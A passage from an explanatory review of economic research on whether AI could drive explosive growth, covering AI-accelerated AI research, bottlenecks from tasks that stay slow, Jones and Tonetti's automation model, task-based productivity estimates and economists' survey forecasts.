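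This calculation is rough. The fourfold gain is the engineers' own opinion, and Cunningham and his co-authors think it is very likely too high. Writing code is also only part of research. Both points suggest that the true figure is lower than 9%. However, 9% is an average over a period in which AI became much more useful to researchers, so the latest models could be worth more per point than earlier ones. Cunningham and his co-authors think the figure is rising.

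The threshold is at least as uncertain as the estimate. The paper also lists a newer estimate that algorithms become ten times as efficient each year. If research effort still only tripled, the threshold would fall from 15% to about 7%, and the loop would already be strong enough to sustain itself. If algorithms instead became 2.5 times as efficient each year, the threshold would rise to about 18%. Given the values chosen in the paper, it is reasonable to conclude that feedback is too weak so far, but that conclusion could easily be wrong.

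### What the AI companies report

Most of the evidence that AI is speeding up AI research comes from the companies that build it. According to Cunningham and his co-authors, Anthropic reported that its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. When Anthropic compared its models with human researchers at making research decisions, Claude Mythos Preview beat the humans 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for models released in 2025. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

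These figures show that the companies use AI far more than before, but they are much weaker evidence of how quickly research is advancing. An AI can write eight times as many lines of code without producing eight times as many useful results. A share that has grown 100-fold must have started at 1% or less. And if companies are putting that much more computing into research, some of their faster progress comes from greater effort, which would make the returns to research lower than they appear. Surveys outside the leading companies find smaller gains. Technical workers who answered METR's survey in 2026 put their gains at 1.4 to 2 times.

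Fast progress is also a poor test of whether the loop sustains itself. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), a theoretical paper, shows that the loop can become self-amplifying before any acceleration is visible, and that progress can be rapid even when the loop is not self-amplifying. A company that doubles its spending on chips every few months may improve its models quickly with hardly any feedback. The paper also finds that several companies that learn from one another's improvements could form a self-amplifying system even if none could alone. Studying a single company might therefore miss it.

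Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* finds that AI software has probably improved faster than the number of human researchers in the field has grown. If AI then took over all the research, progress would accelerate, and the first systems able to do so might produce far more advanced ones within months on the same chips.

Forethought's estimate applies after full automation, so it doesn't contradict the finding that the loop is too weak today. But the estimate depends on how research effort is measured. AI companies have increased their computing along with their staff. If much of the progress came from having more chips to run experiments on, comparing it with the number of researchers alone overstates how productive they were. When Cunningham and his co-authors count computing as well, they find that software and research effort have grown at about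 the same rate, which would put a fully automated loop on the boundary between fading and accelerating.

Even a real acceleration in AI research might do little for the wider economy at first. AI is best at problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly, such as making a program run faster. Some of these gains run out soon. If a program already uses half of a chip's capacity, for instance, its speed can at most double. Progress could therefore speed up only until AI has made the easy improvements. Cunningham and his co-authors also think it plausible that systems would advance rapidly in programming and mathematics while remaining mediocre at messier work, which makes up much of paid work.

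The 15% threshold covers only the loop through better algorithms. It leaves out a second, slower loop, in which better AI brings in money that companies spend on more chips and data. Because of this second loop, progress could accelerate even if the first never became strong enough on its own.

### Limits on the speed of research

In the idea production function, a large enough group of researchers can produce any amount of progress in any length of time, however short. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) argues that this is implausible. He imagines engineers trying to make a robot factory more productive. However many of today's engineers work on it, its productivity will not double in ten minutes, because someone has to find an improvement, install it and test it before starting on the next.

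AI research has similar delays. Some calculations in a training run must wait for earlier ones, so extra chips allow more runs at once but don't make each run shorter. A million AI researchers would also need enough separate, useful work to do, because making the same discovery twice adds nothing. Trammell accepts that AI systems may be easier to coordinate than people, since new copies can start with everything the old ones know, but he points out that copies also share blind spots.

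How automating research affects growth depends on how fast the tools for dividing up research improve. If they keep pace with the number of AI researchers, growth explodes as in the standard models. If they lag somewhat, the explosion comes more slowly. If they improve only slowly, automating research raises the growth rate without making it accelerate indefinitely. Trammell says hardly anyone has studied which case applies, and proposes giving the same research problem to teams of different numbers of AI agents to see when additional agents stop helping.

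Ord defines the generation time as the time from one AI system to the better system it helps to build. He proves a related result, that a model with separate generations can reach infinity only if this time shrinks towards zero fast enough. If there is a shortest possible generation, such as a week to train a model or a year to build a chip factory, there is no singularity, however large each improvement is.

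If each year's ideas help researchers only from the following year, the example with θ = 4 no longer has a singularity, but growth is still explosive. In year 50, when the stock of ideas would be infinite in the original model, it is about 18 times its starting level and growing by 36% a year. Five years later, it is more than 500 times its starting level.

### What would end an explosion

Chips are the first physical limit that automated research would reach. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used only about 10% of its research and development computing for the final training of its models and the rest for experiments. If AI researchers multiply faster than the chips they need to test ideas, most of them will be waiting to run experiments. Economists have tried to estimate how far extra researchers can make up for a shortage of chips, but the results are inconclusive.

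More efficient algorithms may not get around this, because there is evidence that many of the improvements so far work best, or only, with very large amounts of computing. If that continues, researchers who find a much better algorithm would still have to wait for enough chips to run it.

The supply of chips can't keep growing at its recent speed for long. The computing used to train leading models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, or at least a thousandfold every five years. Chips have become cheaper, but spending has also risen steeply, and it can't exceed what the economy produces. Data centres also need land and electricity, and local opposition led companies to cancel at least 20 American projects in the first three months of 2026.

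If AI and robots could build power stations and chip factories themselves, these limits would loosen, but energy would eventually set a harder limit. People now use about 20 terawatts, and the Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight, roughly 6,000 times as much. If energy use grew by 30% a year along with output, it would match the absorbed sunlight in about 33 years, and the heat would make the planet uninhabitable well before then.

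Erdil and Besiroglu complain that people who raise physical limits rarely calculate how much growth those limits would allow. On these figures, the limits leave room for a lot of growth, since even a hundredth of the absorbed sunlight is 60 times present energy use. Output could grow further still if each unit of energy produced more. Ord likewise expects output to follow an S-shaped curve that looks explosive for a while and then levels off, perhaps many orders of magnitude above where it began.

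## Why tasks that stay slow could hold growth down

Tasks that machines can't do, or can't do much faster than people, could hold growth down long before energy or heat does. Davidson and his co-authors left such bottlenecks out when they found that automating 13% of tasks could make growth explode. Many growth economists think bottlenecks are too important to leave out, and this is the main reason they expect slower change than AI researchers do.

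### Weak links and the cost disease

In 1986 the space shuttle Challenger exploded because rubber seals called O-rings had turned brittle in record cold and leaked. The shuttle would have been lost even if every other part had worked perfectly. According to Conversable Economist, the accident helped inspire Michael Kremer's 1993 theory of economic development.

Suppose a product takes 20 steps, and a mistake at any of them ruins it. A firm gets 19 steps right 99% of the time but the last one only 60% of the time, so about half of its products work (0.99^19 × 0.6 ≈ 0.50). Perfecting the 19 good steps would raise that share to 60%, while raising the bad step to 90% would raise it to 74%. Economists call essential steps like the last one weak links. Jones also cites the supply chains that failed during Covid-19 and the ASML machines used to make computer chips as examples.

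Baumol's cost disease, named after the economist William Baumol, applies similar reasoning to growth. In a simple example, an economy has 100 workers, half making goods and half cutting hair. Each worker produces one unit a day, and people want exactly one haircut with every unit of goods. Factory productivity rises by 10% a year, while barbers never get faster. In the first year the economy grows by about 5%, as some factory workers become barbers. After 25 years the factories need only eight workers, and growth has fallen below 1% a year, even though factory productivity is still rising by 10%. Output can never more than double, because even if all 100 workers became barbers, they could give only 100 haircuts a day, up from 50 at the start.

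The "cost" in the name is the rising price of haircuts compared with goods. The price rises because employers have to pay barbers about as much as factory workers, or the barbers would leave.

Aghion, Jones and Jones applied Baumol's idea to AI in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017). They argued that growth may depend less on what people produce well than on what is essential and hard to improve. Research also includes such tasks. In his 2026 essay, Jones points out that computers invert matrices very quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test.

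### What unlimited software would be worth

In the haircut example, no quantity of goods can replace a haircut. Most tasks can make up for one another to some extent, and the elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, combine the output of separate tasks (Y₁, Y₂ and so on) into total output Y:

Y^((σ−1)/σ) = Y₁^((σ−1)/σ) + Y₂^((σ−1)/σ) + …

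If σ is below 1, the exponents are negative, so a task with enormous output adds almost nothing to the sum, and the scarcest tasks determine total output, Y. If σ is 1 or more, unlimited output of a single task makes Y unlimited.

The equation leads to a simple formula for the gain from making some tasks infinitely productive. In a competitive economy, each task's share of total spending equals its share of the sum. If tasks with a combined share s become infinitely productive, their terms fall to zero and the sum shrinks to 1 − s of its old value. Solving for Y shows that output rises by the factor:

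(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

Jones and Tonetti apply the formula to software, which is about 2% of GDP, and to all cognitive work, meaning anything a remote worker could do at a computer. Labour receives about two thirds of GDP, and they assume that half of this pays for cognitive work, so s is one third for cognitive work.

| σ | Gain from unlimited software (s = 2%) | Gain from unlimited cognitive work (s = 1/3) |
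|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.9% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 6% | 3.4 times as much output |
| 0.9 | 20% | 38 times as much output |
| 1 | unlimited | unlimited |

(The paper prints 18% for cognitive work at σ = 0.3, but the formula gives 19%.)

At σ = 0.5, tasks combine in the formula like the legs of a journey. Suppose a trip takes three hours, one of them by train. If the train were instantaneous, the trip would take two hours, and a traveller could make 50% more trips in the same time. A train ten times as fast would already save 54 minutes, so one a million times as fast would save only about six more. This may be why computers have improved so much without raising the growth rate.

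The formula probably understates what AI could do, for two reasons. First, it holds the output of the other tasks fixed, as though the people whose cognitive work AI took over stopped working. If they all moved to the remaining human tasks and did them as well as the people already there, the same equation would give a gain of about 48% at σ = 0.3, instead of 19%.

Second, the software calculation covers only what software does today. Cheap programming would also let software take over tasks that people now do, and Jones and Tonetti find that this kind of automation has produced most past growth.

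### Automation since 1950

National statistics record an economy's capital, labour and output, but not which tasks its machines perform. Jones and Tonetti considered hiring research assistants to search the literature on each industry, but used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool instead. They asked it to list at least 100 essential tasks per industry that people could in principle do, such as engine assembly in car manufacturing, and to estimate what fraction of each task was automated in different years. They then averaged the answers.

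By this measure, machines did 33% of the tasks in American private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. Each year they took over about 1.7% of the tasks people still did.

A firm switches a task from a worker to a machine when the machine costs the same as the worker, so it gains nothing at first. The gain comes later, as the machine keeps improving while the worker improves little. Jones and Tonetti doubt that a college graduate today, without a computer, is much better at inverting matrices or writing essays than one in 1950.

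They then estimate how much faster machines improve:

1. The productivity of labour, in the sense their model uses, grew by 2.3% a year.
2. Automation raises this figure because it concentrates the same workers on fewer tasks. The effect is x/(1 − σ), where x is the 1.7% of remaining tasks that machines take over each year. At σ = 0.3 it comes to 2.4%.
3. That leaves about −0.1% a year for people getting better at their tasks and for every other source of progress.
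4. TFP nevertheless grew by 1.2% a year. Capital receives about 35% of income, so machines must have improved roughly 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people (0.35 × 3.6 − 0.1 ≈ 1.2).

The estimate assumes that, on average, firms first automate the tasks on which labour is most expensive. Jones and Tonetti defend this assumption with Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks hard for people, such as chess, tend to be easy for machines, and vice versa. Because some tasks may cost more than the average, they treat 3.6 points as a minimum.

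Finally, they calculate what would have happened if machines had kept improving after 1950 but had never taken over another task. At least 87% of later TFP growth would have disappeared, because the two thirds of tasks that machines didn't yet do in 1950 would have held growth back. The tasks machines already did would have become so cheap that they hardly mattered, and capital's share of income would have fallen to almost nothing.

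The losses are smaller in individual industries, partly because most of those calculations start in 1987. Freezing automation in that year would have removed at least 57% of TFP growth in car manufacturing, 50% in retail and 20% in computers.

The 87% figure is far less certain than it looks. In January 2026, Jones and Tonetti put the loss at essentially all TFP growth, and called the use of ChatGPT the key "weak link" in their results. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a talk they gave in February, attributes around half of past growth to automation.

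A check in the March version matters more than the changes between drafts. If automation proceeded at half the speed ChatGPT reported, the minimum gap between machines and people would fall from 3.6 points a year to 0.1, and Jones and Tonetti report no figure for lost growth in that case. ChatGPT may well be right about the broad trend, but nobody has yet compared its answers with a count made by people. The printed instructions for car manufacturing even include a request to consider the fraction of farms that have automated each task, evidently left over from the instructions for agriculture.

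### Two simulations of the future

To project future growth, Jones and Tonetti combine this history with an idea production function. In their model, more output funds more research, which improves machines. Better machines then take over more tasks and raise output again. They run the model once with machines improving as they have across the economy since 1950, and once with all machines improving as fast as those in the computer industry.

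If historical patterns continue, growth speeds up very slowly. In the March version, incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than if growth had stayed constant, and growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. The 2060 figure was 19% in the January version, and it is 15% in Jones's slides from May, for what appears to be the same year. These differences between versions are small for a forecast that far ahead.

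If the whole economy behaves like computing, growth exceeds 6% a year by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040, when incomes are about 2.4 times their trend level. Output becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. The growth Jones showed in May was faster, at 13% where the March version has just under 10%.

The computing simulation begins in 2020 with growth of 4.2% a year, about twice the actual rate. Its dates are therefore already wrong, and are better read as years after an economy starts to behave like computing. Growth would take about 20 years from that point to approach 10%, which is quite gradual given that the simulation assumes computer-like progress even in nursing and plumbing.

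Whether growth eventually explodes depends on whether the last few tasks can be automated. Jones and Tonetti try a case in which 3% of tasks never can be. Machines then become so productive that only those tasks limit growth, which falls to 0.5% a year, the rate at which they assume people's productivity improves. If historical patterns continue, growth looks the same in this case as under full automation for the next 75 years, so data from the coming decades might not show which case applies.

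The strength of the whole feedback loop comes down to a number Φ, for which Jones and Tonetti give this approximation:

Φ ≈ (improvement of people + x/(1 − σ)) / initial growth of total output

If people always keep some tasks, but fewer and fewer of them, growth explodes when Φ is above 1. When Φ is below 1, income growth settles at Φn/(1 − Φ), where n is population growth. Based on historical patterns, Φ is about 0.95, so with population growing by 1% a year, income growth would eventually reach 19% a year. Even the cautious simulation therefore leads to almost explosive growth, but only after a very long time.

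These long-run results are sensitive to the assumptions. At Φ = 0.9, the eventual growth rate would be 9% instead of 19%, and it would be zero if the population stopped growing. The values chosen in January put Φ above 1. The forecasts for 2060 depend much less on whether Φ is above or below 1.

### Signs of an approaching singularity

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2015), the economist William Nordhaus proposed looking for signs of an approaching singularity in ordinary economic statistics. His tests are based on how easily buyers and firms can replace other things with computing as it gets cheaper. If they can do so easily, they buy so much more computing that it takes up a growing share of spending, and the whole economy grows more like its fastest part. If they can't, computing's share shrinks and the slow parts increasingly determine overall growth, as with the haircuts.

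A singularity driven by machines should therefore show up as faster productivity growth, more capital per unit of output and a rising share of income for capital, especially for computers and software. Nordhaus concluded that a singularity was not near.

Newer figures give mixed evidence on whether a singularity is approaching. Growth in income per person has stayed near 2%, which counts against it. A singularity would also require capital's share of income to rise, and in private business that share was 35% in 1950, 33% in 1975 and 2000, and 42% in 2023. But weaker competition can also raise the share, since profits count as income from capital.

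Computing provides the most direct test, and it supports the opposite conclusion. Jones and Tonetti report that the share of income paid for information technology rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% during the boom of the late 1990s. It has since fallen to 3.0%, even though computers became vastly more powerful and spread into nearly every workplace. A value of σ below 1 would predict this combination of much greater use and a smaller share of income.

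However, the fall doesn't show that σ is as low as 0.3. Suppose computing power grew 1,000-fold relative to the rest of the economy while computers kept doing the same tasks. At σ = 0.3, their share of income would have fallen by a factor of 10 million. A decline from 4.3% to 3.0% would imply a σ of about 0.95. The usual explanation for such a small decline is that computers also took over many new tasks, which kept their share from falling further, so the true σ must be lower than 0.95. Economists can't estimate how much lower from these data without a separate measure of those new tasks.

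Nordhaus's tests might also give little warning. In one of Jones and Tonetti's cases, the share of tasks left to people shrinks towards zero without ever reaching it. Growth then keeps rising, without limit in the computing simulation, but capital's share of income stays near 36%, so someone watching that share alone would see nothing unusual.

The recent surge in data-centre spending could reverse the fall in computing's share. But that spending is an expense for the companies, and it brings in computing income only if customers pay enough to use the data centres.

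### How low σ is

Jones and Tonetti take their σ of 0.3 from research on how easily capital replaces labour. They cite a review of many such studies, whose preferred average is 0.3, and two newer papers with estimates of 0.4 to 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.7. When labour is expensive, a firm can rely more on tasks that machines already do, or it can automate further tasks. The estimates reflect both responses, but σ covers only the first, so Jones and Tonetti regard the estimates as upper limits for σ.

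Other economists use the same kind of evidence but choose higher values of σ. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports that models of AI-driven growth typically set σ between 0.5 and 0.67. GATE, a model of AI automation by the research organisation Epoch AI, uses 0.61 and allows values up to 0.83. By Jones and Tonetti's formula, unlimited cognitive work would raise output by about 89% at 0.61 and sevenfold at 0.83. Modest changes in σ, which nobody has measured directly, can therefore raise the predicted gain from one fifth to several times current output.

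The same 2026 paper reports that estimates of how well computing can replace human researchers in AI research range from not at all to easily.

The historical accounts offer some help because they tie σ to the speed of automation. If σ were 0.7 and automation had moved at the rate ChatGPT reported, the remaining growth, from people and all other progress, would have been roughly −3% a year since 1950. It is hard to believe that workers, or the economy around them, got worse that quickly for seven decades. But if automation was only half as fast as ChatGPT reported, a σ of about 0.65 would fit the record as well as 0.3 does at the reported rate. Anyone who argues for a much higher σ therefore has to accept that automation was slower than ChatGPT reported.

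This also means the simulation based on historical patterns depends less on σ than one might expect. Φ contains σ and the automation rate only in the combination x/(1 − σ), which past growth largely determines. A higher σ would therefore imply that past automation was slower, leaving Φ about the same. The formula for unlimited cognitive work has no such offset, so its results should carry much less weight.

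### How fast machines take over the remaining tasks

A more promising objection is that AI will take over tasks faster than earlier machines did. At 1.7% a year, the share of tasks left to people would take about 170 years to fall from 19% to 1%. At 4%, roughly the rate in the computer industry, it would take about 75 years. In the simulations the rate rises over time, so growth explodes sooner, but the tasks that take longest to automate still slow it down.

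In *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post responding to a talk by Jones, Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040. The post argues that AI crossed a threshold about a decade ago, when systems began to transfer what they learned from one task to another. Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect. Bayesian Investor expects robots that can do general labour as well as a typical person by about 2030. After that, weak links such as energy would still limit growth, but human labour mostly would not, so the low σ that slows growth in the simulations would matter far less.

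If such robots arrived by the predicted date, Jones and Tonetti's equations would also produce very fast growth, as Bayesian Investor says. The disagreement is about when the robots will arrive. The blog post supports its date with METR's measurements, which show AI completing longer and longer tasks, and claims that the pattern extends to physical work. That claim is the weak step, because METR's tests involve computer tasks. Jones's counterexample is self-driving cars, which have taken more than 20 years to develop since a 2005 race held by DARPA, the US defence research agency.

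Jones and Tonetti think some tasks will need people for several decades, such as rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class and helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. Bayesian Investor replies that AI will soon outperform people at any of these tasks that economic growth requires, and that growth may not require care for dementia patients.

This is right about expanding production, since a company can build chip factories and power stations without kindergarten teachers. But it is less convincing about living standards. If machines make everything else cheap, people may spend much of their income on care and teaching, and slow progress in these would have a larger effect on what they can buy. The number of machines could grow explosively while the things people want from one another improve much less.

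In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) complains that Jones and Tonetti's model contains nothing specific to AI. The model has a single stock of ideas, which improves machines at every task in the same proportion. Better AI can't speed up AI research separately from research in general, so the model leaves out the software feedback loop described in the previous section. It also leaves out any effort to aim research at the weak links, although companies could earn the most by fixing them.

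*Data-Driven Automation* (2026), by Maryam Farboodi and two co-authors, models machines that improve at a task by collecting data as they do it. When σ is below 1, slow tasks hold back output, but this also leads firms to put more capital into them, and these tasks then produce more data and improve faster. For example, a warehouse whose robots sort parcels faster than they pack them would buy more packing robots, which would learn from each parcel. In the model, automation keeps spreading, enough to outweigh the cost disease.

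But firms also had strong reasons to remove weak links from 1950 to 2023, and the automation rate in private business still stayed at around 2% a year, slowing slightly after 2000. The rate rose substantially in the software industry, so faster automation is possible, at least where the work is already digital. This history suggests that incentives won't speed up automation across the economy unless AI also makes the remaining tasks easier to automate.

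Coey also proposes adding digital workers to the model, as a kind of labour that companies can increase by investing in AI. Jones and Tonetti's machines can already replace people at any task, but they become good enough at one task after another. An AI that could fill a whole job might take over many tasks in the same year, so adding digital workers would mainly change the timing. Coey admits that suggesting such extensions is much easier than building them.

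### Whether the list of tasks is fixed

The final objection is that Jones and Tonetti assume a fixed list of tasks, but some of today's tasks, such as repairing computers and filling in electronic spreadsheets, did not exist in 1900. They deal with this by defining tasks broadly and treating inventions as new ways to do old ones. For example, farmers have always tilled the soil, first by hand, later with an ox and a plough, and now with a tractor that steers by satellite.

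Defining tasks broadly makes it easier to defend the assumption that they are essential, but harder to test it. Carrying letters once looked essential to running a business, and then email replaced most of it. This is an example of the economy getting around a weak link if the task is "deliver letters", but of ordinary automation if the task is "send a message". An economist today might likewise count a task as essential that people will later stop needing, in which case AI could raise growth without learning to do it.

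New tasks can also hold growth down when every task is essential, because each one is another possible bottleneck, especially if it needs people. Companies that use AI agents, for instance, may have to check the agents' work, a job that hardly existed a few years ago. If tasks were easy to substitute for one another, new ones would only add options. Jones and Tonetti also explored a version in which new kinds of goods bring new tasks with them. They say this complicates the model substantially but leads to many of the same predictions.

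## Estimates and forecasts of AI's effect on growth

The growth models described so far predict anything from a few tenths of a percentage point of extra growth to infinite output, depending on numbers that nobody has measured well. Economists who want an estimate for the next ten years usually use a simpler method, multiplying estimates of how much of the economy's work AI can help with and how much money it saves on that work.

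The MIT economist Daron Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, set out the best-known version of this method. It uses a result called Hulten's theorem:

productivity gain = share of GDP affected × average cost saving

Suppose a task makes up 5% of an economy's costs and becomes 20% cheaper. The economy can now produce the same output for 1% less (0.05 × 0.20), and can use the savings to produce about 1% more.

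The formula is an approximation that works well for small savings. Jones and Tonetti's equation gives an output gain of 0.9% in this example if σ is 0.3, and 1.1% if σ is 1. Weak links therefore hardly affect an estimate like this one, though they matter enormously when a third of all tasks become infinitely productive.

### Acemoglu's calculation

Acemoglu's estimate combines four numbers:

1. Tasks worth 19.9% of GDP are "exposed" to AI, meaning that AI could save a significant part of the time they take.
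2. Using AI will be profitable for 23% of those tasks. This leaves 4.6% of GDP (0.199 × 0.23).
3. Where firms use AI, they save 27% of their labour costs. This is the average of a 14% gain for customer service staff and a 40% gain for people doing professional writing.
4. Labour accounts for 57% of the cost of the affected tasks, so the total cost falls by about 15% (0.27 × 0.57).

Multiplying 4.6% by the 15% cost saving gives a TFP gain of 0.7% over ten years, or 0.07 percentage points a year. In his own article for Fortune (2024), Acemoglu puts the cost saving at 14% and the ten-year gain at 0.66%. For a household with an income of $80,000, a 0.7% gain is worth $560 a year after ten years.

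### A tenfold difference from the same formula

Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, used Acemoglu's formula with their own reading of the evidence and estimated a gain almost ten times as large as his.

| | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of GDP exposed to AI | 19.9% | 60% | 3.0 |
| Share of exposed tasks where AI is profitable | 23% | 50% | 2.2 |
| Saving in labour costs | 27% | 40% | 1.5 |
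| Labour's share of costs | 57% | 57% | 1.0 |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.7% | 6.8% | 9.7 |
| TFP gain per year, in percentage points | 0.07 | 0.68 | 9.7 |

Aghion and Bunel use moderately higher values than Acemoglu for three inputs, and multiplying them gives a much larger estimate. With the lowest and highest values they find in the literature, the gain ranges from 0.07 to 1.24 percentage points a year.

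The largest difference is in exposure. Acemoglu's figure comes from a study that rated individual tasks, while Aghion and Bunel's comes from one that rated the abilities jobs require. The second study reports a share of tasks, which Aghion and Bunel assume is similar to the share of GDP. *We are driving in the fog* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, compared five measures of exposure. Two use records of what workers do with AI, and the other three rely on experts' judgements, ChatGPT's own ratings and job advertisements. The measures differ most for the jobs that people consider most at risk, such as telemarketers, tax preparers and writers.

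The second input, profitability, comes from a study of computer vision, which found that at current costs AI would pay for itself in only 23% of the vision tasks it could do. Using this figure for a ten-year forecast assumes that AI gets no cheaper. Aghion and Bunel instead assume that the cost of computing keeps falling at its recent rate of 22% a year, which raises the share to about 50%. If the cost fell by 50% a year, the share would reach about 80%. Their approach is more sensible, since computing has become cheaper for decades, although both estimates assume that the vision results also hold for language.

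The third difference is that Aghion and Bunel include an experiment in which programmers worked 56% faster with AI. Acemoglu leaves it out because the task was too narrowly defined. Aghion and Bunel also use the roughly 25% gain that the customer service staff reached after a few months, instead of the 14% from the first month.

Growth estimates depend less on how much AI cuts costs than on how many tasks it affects. If AI did all the labour for free in the 4.6% of the economy that Acemoglu expects it to affect, total factor productivity would rise by only 2.6% over ten years, less than half of Aghion and Bunel's estimate.

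Most of the other estimates are closer to theirs than to his. *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence* (Filippucci, Gal and Schief, 2026) projects the gains for 65 American industries and finds that AI could add up to 0.9 points a year to TFP growth over the next decade. Their 2024 estimate was 0.25 to 0.6 points. Anthropic reached 0.7 to 1.8 points using records of what people do with Claude, according to the blog post *AI Economics* (2026). Such records have the advantage of showing real use rather than what AI could do in theory, but people mostly bring Claude the tasks it is good at, and Anthropic sells the product.

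Jonathan Haskel of Imperial College London starts from firms' investments in software, data and other intangibles. His central estimate is that AI adds up to 1 percentage point a year to labour productivity growth in the United States and about 0.3 in Europe, according to a talk summary published by the research institute MS2Discovery. These figures aren't directly comparable with the TFP figures, because labour productivity also rises when workers get more equipment.

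Aghion and Bunel also tried a historical comparison. European labour productivity growth rose from 1.8% a year before the First World War to 3.1% between 1921 and 1932, as electricity spread. American growth rose from 1.4% to 2.2% with the computer boom after 1995. If AI did as well as either technology, it would add 0.8 to 1.3 percentage points to annual productivity growth. But this method assumes that AI will match electricity or computers, which is part of the question. It also attributes all of the faster growth to the new technology, although electricity probably explains only about half of the acceleration in American factories.

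### What the method leaves out

The task-by-task formula counts savings on work that people already do. Applied to electricity in 1900, it would have counted the fuel saved by replacing a steam engine with a motor but missed the gains from redesigning the factory. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) describes the growth from a general-purpose technology as a series of overlapping "light bulb" effects, because each new product or way of working gives its own temporary boost. The formula measures only the first of these boosts.

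Aghion and Bunel's estimate also leaves out faster research, so they treat it as a possible lower bound. But they don't expect discoveries to turn into growth automatically. For example, an AI system called GNoME has suggested new materials, but someone still has to test them in a laboratory. They also say the estimate could be too high, because a few large companies control most of the data and computing power that AI needs and could use this to keep out new competitors.

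The third omission is future improvement in AI. The estimated 27% saving in labour costs is based on experiments from 2023 or earlier, which tested AI assistants that helped people write, program or answer customers. An AI that could complete the work alone could save much more, and it would be useful for more tasks.

Acemoglu's main reply is that the remaining tasks are harder. He argues that the early experiments covered tasks that are easy to learn and have a clear measure of success, whereas much other work depends on context. In the Fortune article he gives the example of doctors, who could use AI for diagnosis and prescriptions only if the models became much more reliable. He also warns that some new tasks may do harm. For instance, a company that gets better at manipulating people online adds to GDP while making its users worse off.

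His argument about reliability was strong in 2024 but weakens as the models improve, because his inputs reflect what AI could do, and what it cost, when the studies were made. The ten-year horizon supports his estimate better, because a drug that AI discovers this year still needs years of trials, and firms may take just as long to reorganise. But the gain would stay below 0.1 points a year only if both obstacles lasted, since even modest increases in all three inputs multiply to several times his estimate.

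### What experts forecast

Formulas like this one can't include everything an economist knows, so another approach is to ask economists what they expect. Karger and colleagues ran a survey of this kind between October 2025 and February 2026. Their final sample had 69 economists, 52 AI experts (27 from AI companies and 25 from policy organisations), 38 forecasters with proven records and 401 members of the public. The survey took about eight hours, and they paid the experts $100 an hour. Even so, only about 3% of the experts they contacted completed it, and the sample includes only two of the well-known economists they had hoped to recruit.

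Their three scenarios for 2030 differ in what AI can do:

- **Slow:** AI is a capable assistant. It can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day, and robots can unload the dishwasher in some homes.
- **Moderate:** AI can do almost all freelance programming jobs that take five days, and driverless taxis can go anywhere people can drive.
- **Rapid:** AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. It can finish years of research in months or days, and robots can help in any home or factory.

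In the scenarios, AI counted as able to do a task only if it could do it as cheaply and reliably as people do now. But Karger and colleagues told respondents that regulation or other obstacles could still delay the use of these abilities.

The table gives the economists' median forecasts and the average probability they assigned to each scenario.

| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid | Overall forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
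| Probability | 39% | 47% | 14% | – |
| GDP growth per year, 2025–29 | 2.0% | 2.6% | 3.3% | 2.5% |
| Labour productivity growth per year, 2030 | 2.0% | 2.5% | 3.2% | 2.0% |
| Labour productivity growth per year, 2050 | 2.0% | 3.0% | 4.0% | 2.5% |
| Unemployment, 2030 | 5% | 5% | 6% | 5% |
| Unemployment, 2050 | 5% | 6% | 6% | 5% |

The growth forecast of 3.3% under rapid progress covers five years, most of which would pass before the AI in the scenario existed. The forecast for 2045–49 is more informative because machines would by then have surpassed people at most tasks for 15 years or more. For that period, economists expect GDP to grow by only 3.5% a year, and AI experts expect 5.3%. No group's median comes close to explosive growth.

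Unemployment barely changes in these forecasts because people who stop looking for work don't count as unemployed. The share of adults who work or look for work was 62% in early 2026. Economists expect it to fall to 59.2% by 2050 under slow AI progress, mainly because the population is ageing, and to 55% under rapid progress. The difference of 4.2 percentage points is roughly 11 million of the about 270 million Americans aged 16 and over, which Karger and colleagues round to 10 million jobs lost to AI.

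Economists also expect work to move between occupations. If AI progresses rapidly, they forecast that care and service workers will rise from 46% of the labour force in 2025 to 57% in 2050, and that blue-collar workers will fall from 13% to 8%.

To explain their forecasts, economists most often cited slow adoption, with electricity, cars and personal computers as precedents. They also mentioned ageing, trade wars, and shortages of energy and chips. These are good reasons to expect a delay of a decade or two, but they are less convincing for forecasts of 2050. By then, robots that match people in any factory could have been building power stations for 15 years. Karger and colleagues suggest that respondents may have relied too heavily on past growth, which the survey displayed prominently beside the questions.

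The median forecast for growth in 2045–49 under rapid AI progress is 3.5%, but economists are very uncertain about it. The typical economist gives a 10% chance that growth will be 7% or more and a 10% chance that it will be 1% or less.

### Whether they disagree about AI or about economics

Tom Cunningham of METR compiled published forecasts in October 2025. Most economists expected AI to add 0.1 to 1.5% a year to growth, while most people in the AI industry expected 3 to 30%. Karger and colleagues quote his explanation that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics." He thinks economists would forecast much faster growth if they shared the industry's expectations of how capable AI will become.

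The task-by-task estimates partly support him. Acemoglu uses the same economics as Aghion and Bunel, but their results differ because they disagree about how much AI can do, how cheap it will become and how much it saves.

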